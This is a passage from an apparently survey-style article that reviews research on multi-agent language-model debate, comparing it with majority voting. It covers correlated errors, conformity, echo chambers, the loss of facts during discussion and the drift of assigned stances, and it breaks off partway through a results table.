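When the majority was wrong after the first round, however, mixed teams overturned it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of the same model. The vote probably still does better because it starts with nine answers and the debate with three, so it avoids some of the wrong majorities that the debate has to correct.

Teams of weak or middling models beat their best member by at least ten points in 19 combinations of team and task. In those cases, debate gained 13.5 points over the best member and voting gained 16.4. The benefit came from having several models, and discussion did not add to it.

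The studies still disagree about personas, which lowered scores by several points in Ferreira and colleagues' study but raised them slightly in Yang and Wu's. One likely reason is the choice of characters. A "systematic decomposer" has a method to apply to a maths problem, whereas a Zen master who speaks in riddles does not. Ferreira and colleagues say they did not test personas chosen to suit the task. Motger and colleagues warn against comparing results across studies, because every debate system involves about a dozen interacting design choices, some of which researchers often leave unstated.

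### Why different models make the same mistakes

A mixed panel of models from different companies beats its best member less often than we would expect if the models made independent errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions, the two models agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

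Some of this agreement arises because exam writers deliberately include tempting wrong options, but that alone doesn't explain why some pairs of models agree much more than others. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. In the collection of 71 models, a shared developer raised agreement by about two percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by more than five. Accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so a panel of the best available models may share more errors than its mix of developers suggests.

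Kim and colleagues also simulated the effect on job applicants. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were independent, only $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview anywhere. With language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable by any reasonable standard, in which case the models were right to agree. Still, adding a twentieth model to a panel like this brings in far fewer new candidates than you would expect from the number of models.

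Errors in the tests can exaggerate how often models make the same mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 models to over 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found seven questions on which at least 36 of the models chose the same supposedly wrong answer. In six of the seven, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. These cases were rare, however, and the answer key was right for most of the questions that every model got wrong.

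Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model, even when coverage is high. In a test from October 2026, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 current models 305 multiple-choice questions written and checked by people with legal training. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3% right. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

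The best model missed about 29 questions, and for about 24 of them, at least one other model had the right answer. A few of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each question had only four options. The vote discarded a right answer on 14% of the questions. A designer interested only in coverage might prefer a weaker model that fails on different questions to a stronger one that repeats the panel's mistakes.

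### Different methods of reasoning

Agents can also use different methods to work through a question. *Breaking Mental Set to Improve Reasoning through Diverse Multi-Agent Debate* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) proposes this to break mental set, the habit of approaching every new problem with a familiar method. One agent reasons step by step, another first looks for the general principle behind the question, and a third writes a program to calculate the answer. The agents then debate as usual.

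Li and colleagues compared this system with ordinary debate, using five models on text and five on images. On text, it scored 1.7 to 11.3 points lower than ordinary debate with every model. On images, where it used three methods suited to pictures, it scored 0.2 to 3.0 points higher with every model. They suggest that a picture contains more separate clues for the agents to find, while one good line of reasoning can cover everything in a short text question.

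The results on individual tasks suggest another possible cause. A small model may be bad at some of the methods, so an agent assigned to one of them adds mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B, which lost the most accuracy, fell from 55.8% in ordinary debate to 34.6% with distinct methods on competition-style mathematics. The larger Qwen2.5-14B did better with distinct methods on medical exam questions, at 74.6% against 71.4%, though its average accuracy still fell slightly.

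Assigning methods has a practical advantage over assigning personalities because an agent told to write a program has to work differently, whereas an agent told to be a cautious accountant can reason exactly as before and change only its tone. However, the tests measured only final accuracy, so they don't show whether the three methods produced right answers that ordinary debate never proposed.

### Questions without a right answer

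In creative writing, variety is part of what people want from the group. Wenger and Kenett (cited by Kim and colleagues) found that different models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's responses do. Mixing models may therefore add less variety to a brainstorming session than inviting a few more people.

*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) used agents that ran on different models and measured how much the texts from repeated sessions differed in meaning. In one of two settings, the variety score was 3.41 for independent answers followed by a vote, 3.29 for ordinary debate, and 3.91 for a modified debate in which each agent received its own "cognitive lens", an assigned way of looking at the task. Text quality was 79.2 out of 100 with voting, 85.6 with ordinary debate and 84.3 with the modified debate. The three methods ranked the same way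 for variety in the other setting, with scores of 2.89, 2.63 and 3.08.

Here, unlike on multiple-choice questions, assigning perspectives seems to have widened the results with little or no loss of quality. The modified debate also differs from the ordinary one in other ways, so the perspectives may not account for all of the added variety. The measure compares separate sessions, so it shows that a user who ran the system twice would get more varied texts. That is slightly different from one panel raising more ideas about a single question.

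Personas may also help with policy questions, such as whether to close the main street, by prompting an agent to mention consequences it would otherwise leave out. The multiple-choice experiments could not have detected that benefit.

### Telling an agent to disagree

The most direct way to get a different answer is to assign it as a stance. In the system of Liang and colleagues, one agent defends an answer, another must oppose it, and a judge decides. Li and colleagues found that this did worse on text questions than asking a single agent once, with average losses of 1.7 to 12.9 points across the five models they tried. They think the forced objections introduced misleading arguments that weaker models could not reject. An agent that must oppose a correct answer can only use bad arguments, so assigning an opponent widens the range of answers on every question but helps only when the first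 agent is wrong.

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate*, report more mixed results for the same system. On graduate-level science questions, Claude 3.5 scored 44.4% alone and 54.2% when it played all the roles. On questions about photographs of everyday scenes, it did not improve, and another model, Pixtral, fell from 70.3% to 62.2%.

Human organisations have also long assigned dissent, by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the plan the group favours. Schwenk (1990) combined earlier experiments in *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* and found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation that nobody challenged. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared assigned dissenters with sincere ones in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*. Groups came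 up with more and better solutions when someone really held the minority view than when someone only played the part.

Some possible reasons for this difference don't apply to AI agents. People may discount an objection if they know the speaker was told to make it, but agents see only the text the program gives them, and the program can leave that fact out. A human devil's advocate may also go easy on colleagues to protect a career, which an agent doesn't have.

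Another possible reason, which may well apply to language models too, is that someone who sincerely disagrees has usually noticed something the others missed, while an appointed critic has to look for an objection and may not find a good one. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of sincere dissent is a different answer that it gives without being told what to defend. Copies of one model rarely give one on questions where that model makes the same mistake every time, but a second model sometimes does, as the Colombian law test suggests.

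In one example, Zhang and colleagues asked several models to draft the opposing side's reply to an incorrect answer. One model wrote that "as the negative side" it agreed with the answer. Another disagreed, explained where the first agent had misread the question and gave the answer it thought correct. Both models received the same instruction to oppose, but only the second reply helped the debate.

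Zhang and colleagues therefore let the models compete for the roles. For each question, every model drafts a contribution for every role, all the models score the drafts, and the best-scoring model gets the role. With three models, this raised accuracy on the science questions to 59.2%, from 54.2% when the best single model played every role. Assigning the models to roles at random gave between 50.7% and 55.6%. The selection takes a lot of computation, since three models and three roles require nine drafts and 27 scores before the debate begins. Part of the gain may also come from the scoring, which rewards drafts with correct reasoning and so filters out some wrong answers before the debate. But this method lets a designer give the opposing role to a model that has found a real objection, which an instruction to disagree can't guarantee.

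## What does discussion add to a vote?

On questions with a right answer, discussion is worth the extra computation only if it corrects wrong group answers more often than it makes right ones wrong.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debate with voting in *Debate or Vote*, using five copies of a small model and seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, school maths, medicine and formal logic. A single Qwen2.5-7B agent averaged 72.1%. The best form of debate reached 73.8%, and a vote over the five first answers reached 76.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The vote used five answers per question, while even the shortest debate used fifteen.

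With Qwen, the vote's whole lead came from arithmetic, where it scored 99% and debate scored 76%. On the other six sets, the methods scored almost the same, with 73.2% for the vote and 73.4% for debate. With Llama, the vote still led by about two points when arithmetic was excluded. Ferreira and colleagues, who gave both methods the same number of answers, found no consistent advantage for debate either.

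Earlier experiments may have favoured debate partly because of how their scoring programs found the final answer in each response. With the rules Du and colleagues had used to extract answers, debate beat the vote on school maths by 75.3% to 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues told every agent to write its final answer in a fixed format, the vote beat debate by 94.0% to 88.7%. The older rules had evidently missed many correct answers, and more of them among the agents' first answers than among their answers after debate.

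### Agents that only count answers

Choi and colleagues use a simple model to explain why debate has a weak effect. An agent's belief consists of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of six for the right answer and four for a wrong one gives the right answer 60% of the time. After each round, the agent reads everyone's answers, including its own, and adds one to an answer's count each time that answer appears.

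Suppose three agents all start with these counts. After one round, there are four possible outcomes:

| Right answers among the three | Probability | Each agent's new belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 9/13 = 69.2% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 8/13 = 61.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 7/13 = 53.8% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 6/13 = 46.2% |

Weighted by their probabilities, the new beliefs average exactly 60%, the same as before. This works for any starting point. If an agent has $S$ counts in total, believes in the right answer with strength $p$ and reads $n$ answers, it can expect $np$ of them to be right. Its expected new belief is therefore

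$$\frac{pS + np}{S + n} = p.$$

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value equals its current value. In a debate, this means further rounds make no difference on average, although any single debate can move towards the truth or away from it.

A vote, by contrast, benefits from several separate attempts. If each of three agents is right 60% of the time, a vote over their first answers is right 64.8% of the time. After the round in the table, a new vote would be right slightly less often, 64.6% of the time, because all three agents have now read the same set of answers, whether mostly right or mostly wrong. Choi and colleagues also prove that a vote among enough independent agents almost always finds the right answer if that answer is the most likely one. With more than two options, the right answer can be the most likely one even when its probability is well below half, since the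 wrong votes are split.

The martingale assumes that right and wrong answers carry the same weight, so that a good argument persuades no better than a bad one. It also assumes that an agent's peers believe in the right answer, on average, as strongly as the agent does, which is true of identical copies that all read one another. In a mixed group, a weak agent can gain from stronger peers while a strong one loses, but Choi and colleagues show that the group's pooled belief still stays level if everyone reads everyone and all agents have the same total count.

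Real debates follow this pattern only roughly. When Choi and colleagues repeated single rounds of formal-logic debates, the agents' average accuracy changed by no more than about two points. Over five rounds, Qwen's average stayed at 80.2% on medicine but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. These figures start after the first exchange, so they may miss a larger change during it. On arithmetic, the first recorded average is 54%, although a single Qwen agent scored 81%. If agents only counted answers, their accuracy would not be expected to fall like this or to rise.

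### Answers recovered and answers spoiled

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, start from the martingale and work out what has to happen for debate to beat a vote. They sort the questions by the agents' first answers. On a share $V$ of them, the vote is right. On a share $H$, which they call recoverable headroom, the vote is wrong but at least one agent has the right answer. On the remaining share $N$, no agent has it. The gain from debate is then

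$$G = H R + N I - V L,$$

where $R$ is the proportion of correct minority answers that the debate recovers, $I$ is how often it finds a right answer that nobody had proposed, and $L$ is the proportion of correct majorities that it spoils.

In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, the majority is right on 60, only a minority is right on 20, and nobody is right on the other 20. A vote therefore gets 60 right. If a debate reaches the right answer on half of the questions where a minority had it, it gains 10, and if it does so on 5% of those where nobody had it, it gains one more. If it also overturns 10% of the correct majorities, it loses six, for a net gain of five. If it overturns 20%, it loses 12 and ends up one question behind the vote. This happens even though the debate recovers correct minority answers at a much higher rate than it overturns correct majorities, because there are three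 times as many correct majorities.

Final accuracy can hide how many answers debate corrects and how many it makes wrong. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) had three copies of GLM-4.6 debate 200 multiple-choice questions. Before debate, the majority answer was right on 152. Debate made six of these wrong and corrected five of the other 48, so accuracy went from 76.0% to 75.5%.

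How often models change their answers is a poor guide to how often debate turns a correct majority into a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B changed their answers at nearly the same rate, about 70% and 73%, but debate spoiled 8.5% of Llama's correct majorities and only 2.2% of Claude's.

In a larger set of 6,525 debates, mostly among small models, Li and colleagues found that debate corrected a wrong majority vote in 804 cases and overturned a correct one in 251. This raised accuracy by 8.5 points over the first vote, a much better result than in Choi and colleagues' experiments. But the first vote included only three answers, and the program broke ties alphabetically, so some of the gain may have come from settling ties.

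Li and colleagues replayed saved debates to test whether a designer could stop the harmful ones and let the useful ones continue. Stopping all of them would have prevented the 251 losses but also the 804 corrections. They also trained a rule to predict risky debates from how easily the agents changed their minds in a pretest. When they tuned the rule for the best overall result, it never stopped a debate. Most of the losses begin in the first round, but so do many corrections, and the early disagreement looks the same in both cases. Returning to the first majority whenever the first round had overturned it saved 74 answers and lost 56 on a separate set of 1,255 debates, mostly from models that often spoiled correct majorities.

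### Do good arguments persuade better than bad ones?

Debate gains more than it loses only if agents respond to the quality of an argument as well as the number of peers behind it. Zhao and colleagues found that the two models they tested did respond to quality. They took saved debates that contained both right and wrong proposals and showed an agent either correct reasoning or equally long wrong reasoning, with every mention of the answer removed. With both models and both sets of questions, the agent favoured the right answer more after seeing the correct reasoning, typically giving it at least seven times the odds it gave after the wrong reasoning.

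Full debates made the vote slightly more accurate. Across four groups of four agents and five sets of questions, a vote over the agents' first answers was right 76.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 78.1% after one exchange and never exceeded 78.4% in the next four rounds. In the group of ordinary copies of Qwen3-4B, only a minority of agents had the right answer at first on about 7% of questions. Debate corrected the majority on roughly half of these, but it also turned about 5% of correct majorities wrong.

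The same procedure failed with another model, OLMo-3-7B, on competition mathematics. On 3% to 6% of the questions, a minority of agents proposed the correct answer, so debate could have improved on the first vote. Instead, all four groups did worse after debating.

### Choosing agents that complement one another

Since a debate mostly recovers answers that some agent has already proposed, Zhao and colleagues also tried to increase the number of right proposals. They made hundreds of versions of one model by adding small random numbers to its weights, then picked a team of four. They started with the version that solved the most practice questions and repeatedly added the one that solved the most of those still unsolved. A second method, which needs no answer key, scores each version's answer to a question by how many other versions gave the same answer. The aim is a team in which at least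 one member scores high on each question.

On 300 new maths questions, the four versions with the highest individual rankings together proposed a right answer to 278. The team chosen with the answer key did so for 283, and the team chosen without it for 281. One member of the team chosen without the key ranked only 181st out of 500 on its own.

To see whether such teams were useful outside their own subject, Zhao and colleagues chose them on competition mathematics and tested them on 300 questions from five other subjects. The results show each part of their formula, in percentage points:

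| Model and selection | First vote | Recovered | New | Spoiled | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with answer key | 75.3 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, without | 72.3 | 5.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 76.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B, with answer key | 54.0 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 56.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B, without | 55.3 | 5.3 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 58.3 |

The debates mainly helped choose among the answers proposed at the start. Hardly any of the gain came from new answers.

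Zhao and colleagues also compared debate with a vote over 20 samples, matching the number of calls to the model. With Qwen, the vote averaged 71.6%, a debate among ordinary copies 74.8%, and debates among the two complementary teams 76.2% and 77.0%. With OLMo, the figures were 58.2%, 60.1%, 61.5% and 62.6%. Debate led on average with both models, but the averages give a set of 60 questions the same weight as a set of 739. Most of ordinary debate's lead with Qwen comes from 60 questions about morality, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without them, the lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. With OLMo, the vote beat ordinary debate on both large sets of maths problems and lost on graduate-level science.

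The advantage of complementary teams over ordinary debate is better supported. In five repetitions with different random choices, the teams led by 1.0 to 2.0 points on average, but the repetitions did not include a vote. Choosing a team also required testing the 500 versions of Qwen, which took 27 to 110 hours of GPU time for each set of questions.

### How a group settles on a wrong answer

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, offer a mathematical account of why agents follow a mistaken majority. In their model, an agent that reads a question and its peers' messages infers an underlying idea, or concept, and answers accordingly. Let $\theta$ be a possible concept, $x$ the question and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ the messages. The agent's belief in the concept is proportional to

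$$P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(z_j \mid \theta).$$

Each message multiplies the agent's odds, so repeated messages can quickly change its belief. Suppose an agent at first considers the right reading of a question twice as likely as a wrong one. Each peer then sends a message that fits the wrong reading three times as well as the right one. The odds of the right reading to the wrong one fall to 2 to 3 after one message and 2 to 243 after five. The agent has treated the five messages as separate pieces of evidence, although five copies of one model may have made the same mistake.

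Estornell and Liu prove that as more copies of one model join a debate, the chance approaches zero that a round will change which concept they consider most likely. They call this an echo chamber. They also prove that enough similar messages outweigh both the dissenting messages and the question itself. The group's expected accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception. Adding other models may not help, because they are likely to have the same one.

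Two of these results describe what happens as the number of messages grows without limit, while most debates have three to six agents. But in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a strong majority effect with only four peers. They showed GPT-4o agents the peers' answers and varied how many were correct. The agents were right 5.6% of the time with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A lone peer with the right answer therefore convinced few agents, although this is the answer that is most important for a debate to recover.

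One remedy is to change what the agents read. Estornell and Liu showed agents only the messages that differed most from one another, which made them less likely to repeat the majority's answer. They also removed messages that had little to do with the question and asked a model to correct errors in the rest. Compared with ordinary debate among six copies of GPT-3.5, the three steps together raised accuracy from 74% to 79% on school subjects and from 63% to 69% on questions that invite common misconceptions. These results don't show whether the improved debate would beat a vote.

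### Agreement that adds little evidence

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured how much debate makes agents fail together. They tested three models with eight to ten billion parameters, using three copies of one model in each debate. In a control, the agents reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's. Debate scored 1.2 points higher than a vote over the agents' first answers with two of the models, and 0.5 points higher with the third, a difference that chance could explain. However, the share of questions with a unanimous wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 points higher after debate than in the control. The paper also cites Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) among its evidence that debate can amplify errors.

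To express the loss of independence as a number, they use

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1+2\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents being right. Three agents with unrelated errors count as three voters. If the correlation is 0.5, they count as 1.5, and if they are always right or wrong together, they count as one. On questions where the agents had disagreed at first, twelve rounds of debate left the equivalent of 1.02 to 1.07 voters. Agents that had reconsidered alone for as long still counted as 1.70 to 2.10. A user who sees three agents agree after a long debate therefore has little more reason to trust the answer than if one agent had given it.

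When a group reaches agreement through discussion, it often only settles on the answer that won the first vote. Groups that started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous adopted the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases.

Agents also tend to change their answers before they have worked through the arguments in writing. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that had just read their peers' messages and made them answer at once. Depending on the model, 49% to 65% of the agents that went on to change their answer already gave the new one, compared with 13% to 35% in the control condition. The explanation an agent writes afterward may therefore come too late to have caused the change. The reasoning in a peer's message still influenced agents more than its bare answer did, by factors of about 2.2 and 1.5 in the two models for which Batra and colleagues report the split over all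 questions.

An agent's answer also depends on how the prompt describes its peers. In all three models, describing a peer's record on similar questions as strong rather than poor shifted the answer more than describing the peer as a professor rather than an ordinary member of the public. A designer who writes an impressive record into one agent's persona may therefore also increase the influence of that agent's mistakes.

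### Persuaded, or only asked again?

An agent may change its answer during a debate simply because it was asked again rather than in response to its peers. Hao and colleagues separated these two causes using five GPT-4o agents and 4,900 multiple-choice questions. The agents disagreed on about a fifth of the questions, and each agent answered those again under three separate conditions: without seeing its peers' responses, seeing only their answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

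Agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, so counting every change in a debate as conformity would overstate how often agents conform. Hao and colleagues counted a change as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but switched to a peer's answer when it saw what the others had chosen. This happened in 960 (29.3%) of the 3,277 cases where the agent kept its answer when alone. Of these switches, 349 were from a wrong answer to the right one, 295 from the right answer to a wrong one, and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

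In another 487 cases, agents resisted their peers' answers when they saw only the answers, but adopted them when they also read the reasoning. These switches corrected 146 answers and made 166 correct answers wrong. Conformity therefore sometimes helps, but reading the arguments does not reliably improve its results. Hao and colleagues tried a general measure against conformity, which reduced both useful and harmful switches, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

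Models differ widely in how often they change their answers when they reconsider alone. On the same kind of questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. The wording of the prompt also affects the rate. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when the prompt only asked it to answer again, and 16.7% when the prompt told it to reconsider.

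What counts for a user is the group's final answer and its cost:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75.13 | 700 |
| Vote over five first answers | 76.22 | 3,500 |
| Agents reconsider alone, then vote | 77.35 | 4,469 |
| Agents see peers' answers, then vote | 77.18 | 4,522 |
| Agents see answers and reasoning, then vote | 77.35 | 7,019 |

Debate with full reasoning was exactly as accurate as private reconsideration. Each method correctly answered 107 questions that the other got wrong. Debate used 57% more tokens overall, even though the agents debated only the questions they disagreed on. Excluding the first answers, which all the group methods need, debate used 3.6 times as many tokens as private reconsideration.

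Other models benefit somewhat more from their peers. Li and colleagues gave agents the same first answers and let them either debate or revise privately. In 12 settings, private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate when ties counted as wrong. When ties were instead scored by the expected accuracy of choosing randomly among the tied answers, the difference ranged from 1.6 points in favour of debate to 0.4 points against it. Much of debate's advantage therefore came from bringing the agents to a single answer, which a tie-breaking rule can do with less computation. In Batra and colleagues' experiments, debate clearly beat private reconsideration with only one of the three models, and that was because reconsidering alone had made this model worse.

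Debate can also help models that reason at length before they answer, but so can more reasoning. With gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting, three rounds of debate raised accuracy from 69.2% on the first vote to 73.3%. At the medium setting, debate raised it from 74.6% to 77.0%. Moving from low to medium without debate therefore helped more than debating at the low setting, though Li and colleagues did not check whether the two used the same amount of compute.

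### When an answer can be checked

All these methods lose right answers because the group cannot tell which answers are right. Choi and colleagues estimated the size of this loss by using the answer key to make any agent that found the right answer keep it in every later round. With five rounds and Qwen, this raised average accuracy from 70.8% to 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for a simple vote. They also tried protecting the majority's answer, which doesn't require an answer key. This improved ordinary debate but did not beat the vote.

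Tests can supply the missing signal for code, and a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, can supply it for mathematics. With a checker that makes no mistakes, the group in the 100-question example would choose the right answer on all 20 questions where only a minority had it and keep every correct majority answer, so it would score 80 instead of the vote's 60. A low chance of success per proposal can then be acceptable. If each proposal has a 5% chance of being right and the errors are independent, 50 proposals include at least one right answer 92% of the time.

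A checker also changes how much discussion is worthwhile. In Zhao and colleagues' debates, at least one agent had the right answer on 84.0% of the questions at the start. That share rose to 85.3% after one exchange and fell to 79.3% after five, as the agents came to agree. A perfect checker applied to the first answers would therefore have scored 84.0%, compared with the 78.2% that the groups reached by voting after five rounds of debate. If the program keeps the proposals from every round and checks them all, discussion can add right answers without removing any.

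A wider search needs a more reliable checker. Suppose a set of tests passes every correct program and 1% of the wrong ones. If 5% of the proposed programs are correct, 84% of those that pass will be correct. If only one in a thousand is correct, that share falls to about 9%.

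## What is lost when the agents agree, and can it be kept?

When a question has a right answer, a group of agents loses nothing by dropping wrong answers. But on questions of policy or ethics, and in creative work, people may also have wanted the facts and positions that the group drops.

### How many facts survive a discussion?

Wan and colleagues counted the facts that disappeared from debates about 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 news stories. The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and the researchers chose cases on which readers disagreed. GPT-5 broke each background text into short facts, about 12 per dilemma and 16 per news story. It marked more than half of them as critical, meaning that leaving them out could change the answer to a yes-or-no question about the case. These labels are approximate, since people who had to pick the critical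 fact out of two agreed with GPT-5 77% of the time.

GPT-5 then sorted the facts into four overlapping sets, each resembling what one person might know. Every agent received one set and a stance, and wrote a post that mentioned every fact in its set. Over three rounds, the agents read one another's posts and rewrote their own, while GPT-5 checked which facts each post still contained.

The retention measure compares two sets of facts, $X$ and $Y$, by dividing the number they share by the number they contain together:

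$$J(X,Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{|X \cup Y|}.$$

In one dilemma, someone asks whether it would be wrong to let their boyfriend miss a holiday by not reminding him again to renew his passport. One agent started with six facts about the case. After two rounds, its post contained two of them and one taken from another agent. The two sets share two facts and contain seven altogether, so the agent's retention was 2/7, or 29%.

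This measure lowers an agent's score for learning something. An agent that kept its six facts and added six from its peers would score only 50%. The group's score doesn't have this problem, because it compares all the facts given to the agents with all those that appear in at least one post. It is simply the share of facts that anyone still mentions. Before the discussion, practically every critical fact appeared somewhere. After three rounds, these percentages remained:

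| Model | Dilemmas, everyone reads everyone | News, everyone reads everyone | Dilemmas, chain | News, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5 | 32.2 | 36.0 | 27.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7 | 64.8 | 77.5 | 63.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 78.3 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 70.9 |

In a chain, where each agent reads only its immediate neighbours, GPT-4.1 agents lost more than 72% of the critical facts about news stories, while Qwen agents lost 29%. The choice of model made a much bigger difference than who read whom. GPT-4.1 may have lost more partly because it writes shorter summaries. When Wan and colleagues asked the models to describe 100 news articles briefly, GPT-4.1 used 87 words on average, Qwen 133 and Gemini 146.

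Rewriting loses some facts even without discussion. GPT-4.1 agents that revised their news posts three times without reading anyone else's lost 19% of the critical facts, compared with 68% when every agent read all the others' posts. Discussion caused most of the loss, but the prompts made that loss hard to avoid. After the first post, an agent no longer received its list of facts. It saw only its own previous post and those of its peers, and it had to fit its revised view into one paragraph. It was instructed to keep as many known facts as possible, but it could not recover a fact that was missing from every post it read. Pasting the original list into each prompt might prevent much of the loss, though Wan and colleagues did not test this.

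Specific facts disappeared more often than general ones. On a scale from 1 (fine detail) to 5 (broad summary), the surviving facts averaged 2.73 and the lost ones 2.33. In the main street debate, a general statement that the city must protect access would be more likely to survive than the fact that the nearest permit bay is 400 metres from the pharmacy.

The facts that survive the debate can be true and still mislead. GPT-5 judged that the facts still mentioned by at least one agent would seriously mislead a reader in 31% of the dilemmas after one round and 65% after three. For news stories, the figure rose from 34% to 58%. When GPT-5 considered only the facts that every agent mentioned, the figure was about 90% or higher throughout. That is a harsh test, because the agents started with different facts and may never have had many in common.

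Wan and colleagues also chose dilemmas on which almost all people agreed and a single model gave the accepted answer when it saw the full background. After discussion, the group's majority was wrong in 19.2% of these cases. They attribute the errors to the lost facts, but the agents had also started with partial information and assigned stances, either of which could have caused the errors. Because the single model had answered every chosen case correctly, the group could not do better.

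Agents can retain false information even as they lose true information. In another test, one agent received a false claim about a news story and a stance opposite to the other agents'. By the end, 37% of the honest agents repeated the claim, although GPT-4.1 had recognised every such claim as false when given the whole article.

### Facts that people never mention

Human groups are bad at combining what their members know. Wan and colleagues cite a study of this problem, *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), as a basis for their design. In the study, groups of four students chose a candidate for student president. Each student read only part of the information, so the best candidate did not look best to most of them. The groups could have found that candidate by pooling what they knew, but they usually chose the one most members had preferred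 before the discussion. This happened because they spent much of the discussion on information that they already shared or that supported their existing preferences.

AI agents can lose information after they have shared it. The students often failed to mention what only they knew, whereas Wan and colleagues' agents stated nearly all their facts at the start, because the prompt told them to, and dropped them later. A designer can prevent this more easily than a chairperson can get committee members to say everything relevant they know, because the program already has the first posts and can save them.

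### Do the agents give up their positions?

Wan and colleagues measured the spread of positions with stance entropy. If a share $p$ of the agents answers yes, then

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

For eight agents, an even split gives an entropy of 1, a split of six to two gives 0.81, seven to one gives 0.54, and unanimity gives 0. Among GPT-4.1 agents, entropy fell each round as they moved towards the same answer.

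Qian found that agents changed their opinions much less when they had formed those opinions themselves. Committees of two or three agents answered 50 survey questions about political and social issues, such as whether a university education matters more for boys than for girls. The agents then replied to one another for four or five turns. At each turn, the agent received an instruction to seek common ground, an instruction to challenge the other's position, or no instruction about tone.

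Tone strongly affected how much agreement the agents expressed. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies but 10% to 19% of hostile ones. But their answers to the survey questions barely changed. By the end, they still chose their original option in 92% to 97% of comparisons. Qian also secretly told some agents to oppose their partner's main conclusion. The partners changed their option in 7.7% of these cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates.

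One reason for this stability is that the agents seldom disagreed. When the prompt didn't specify a tone, they strongly agreed with 65% to 92% of the messages they received, so few had any reason to switch. Having already stated an answer also seems to make an agent less likely to change it. Qwen3.8-27B gave the option it eventually chose an average probability of 46% before it had stated an answer, and 93% once its own answer was in the transcript.

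The agents sometimes became less sure of their arguments without changing their answer, which Qian's count of changed options does not measure. When Qwen and its partner kept disagreeing, Qwen's rating of its own earlier position fell from 6.7 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale.

### Assigned views and a model's own

The two sets of results are compatible if agents gradually abandon an assigned stance for their model's own view, but keep a view that was the model's own from the start. Wan and colleagues found some evidence of a pull toward the model's own view when they asked each model directly for its answer and compared it with the majority stance after the discussion. The two matched in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and on which agents read which others. Chance alone would produce a match about half the time, so the pull was real but moderate.

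*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) tests how long assigned views last. Ten agents on the same model discussed government subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. Five had personas strongly in favour, such as a climate scientist who considers subsidies a moral necessity, and five had personas strongly against, such as the head of a taxpayers' union. After each round, every agent rated three supportive and three critical statements from 1 to 7. The researchers converted the ratings into a score from −1, fully against subsidies, to 1, fully in favour. If all six statements count equally, an agent that rates each supportive statement 6 and each critical statement 2 scores 0.67.

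In a control, the agents filled in the questionnaire for 20 rounds without writing or reading any arguments. Every agent stayed on its assigned side, whichever of five models it ran on. Discussion changed this for some models but not for others:

| Model | Still on assigned side after discussion (%) | Average change in score, alone | Average change in score, with discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
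| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
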